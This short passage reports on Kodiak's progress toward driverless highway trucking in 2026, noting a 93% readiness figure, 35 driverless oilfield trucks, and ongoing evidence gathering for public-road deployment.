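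By the end of August 2026 the highway figure had reached 93%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The remaining work was mostly final engineering checks. Kodiak had 35 driverless trucks in the oilfield by mid-2026. It uses the same core driving system there and on the highway, and believes that the oilfield data speeds up its highway work. But more than a year after its first driverless deliveries, it was still gathering the evidence for using that system among the public.
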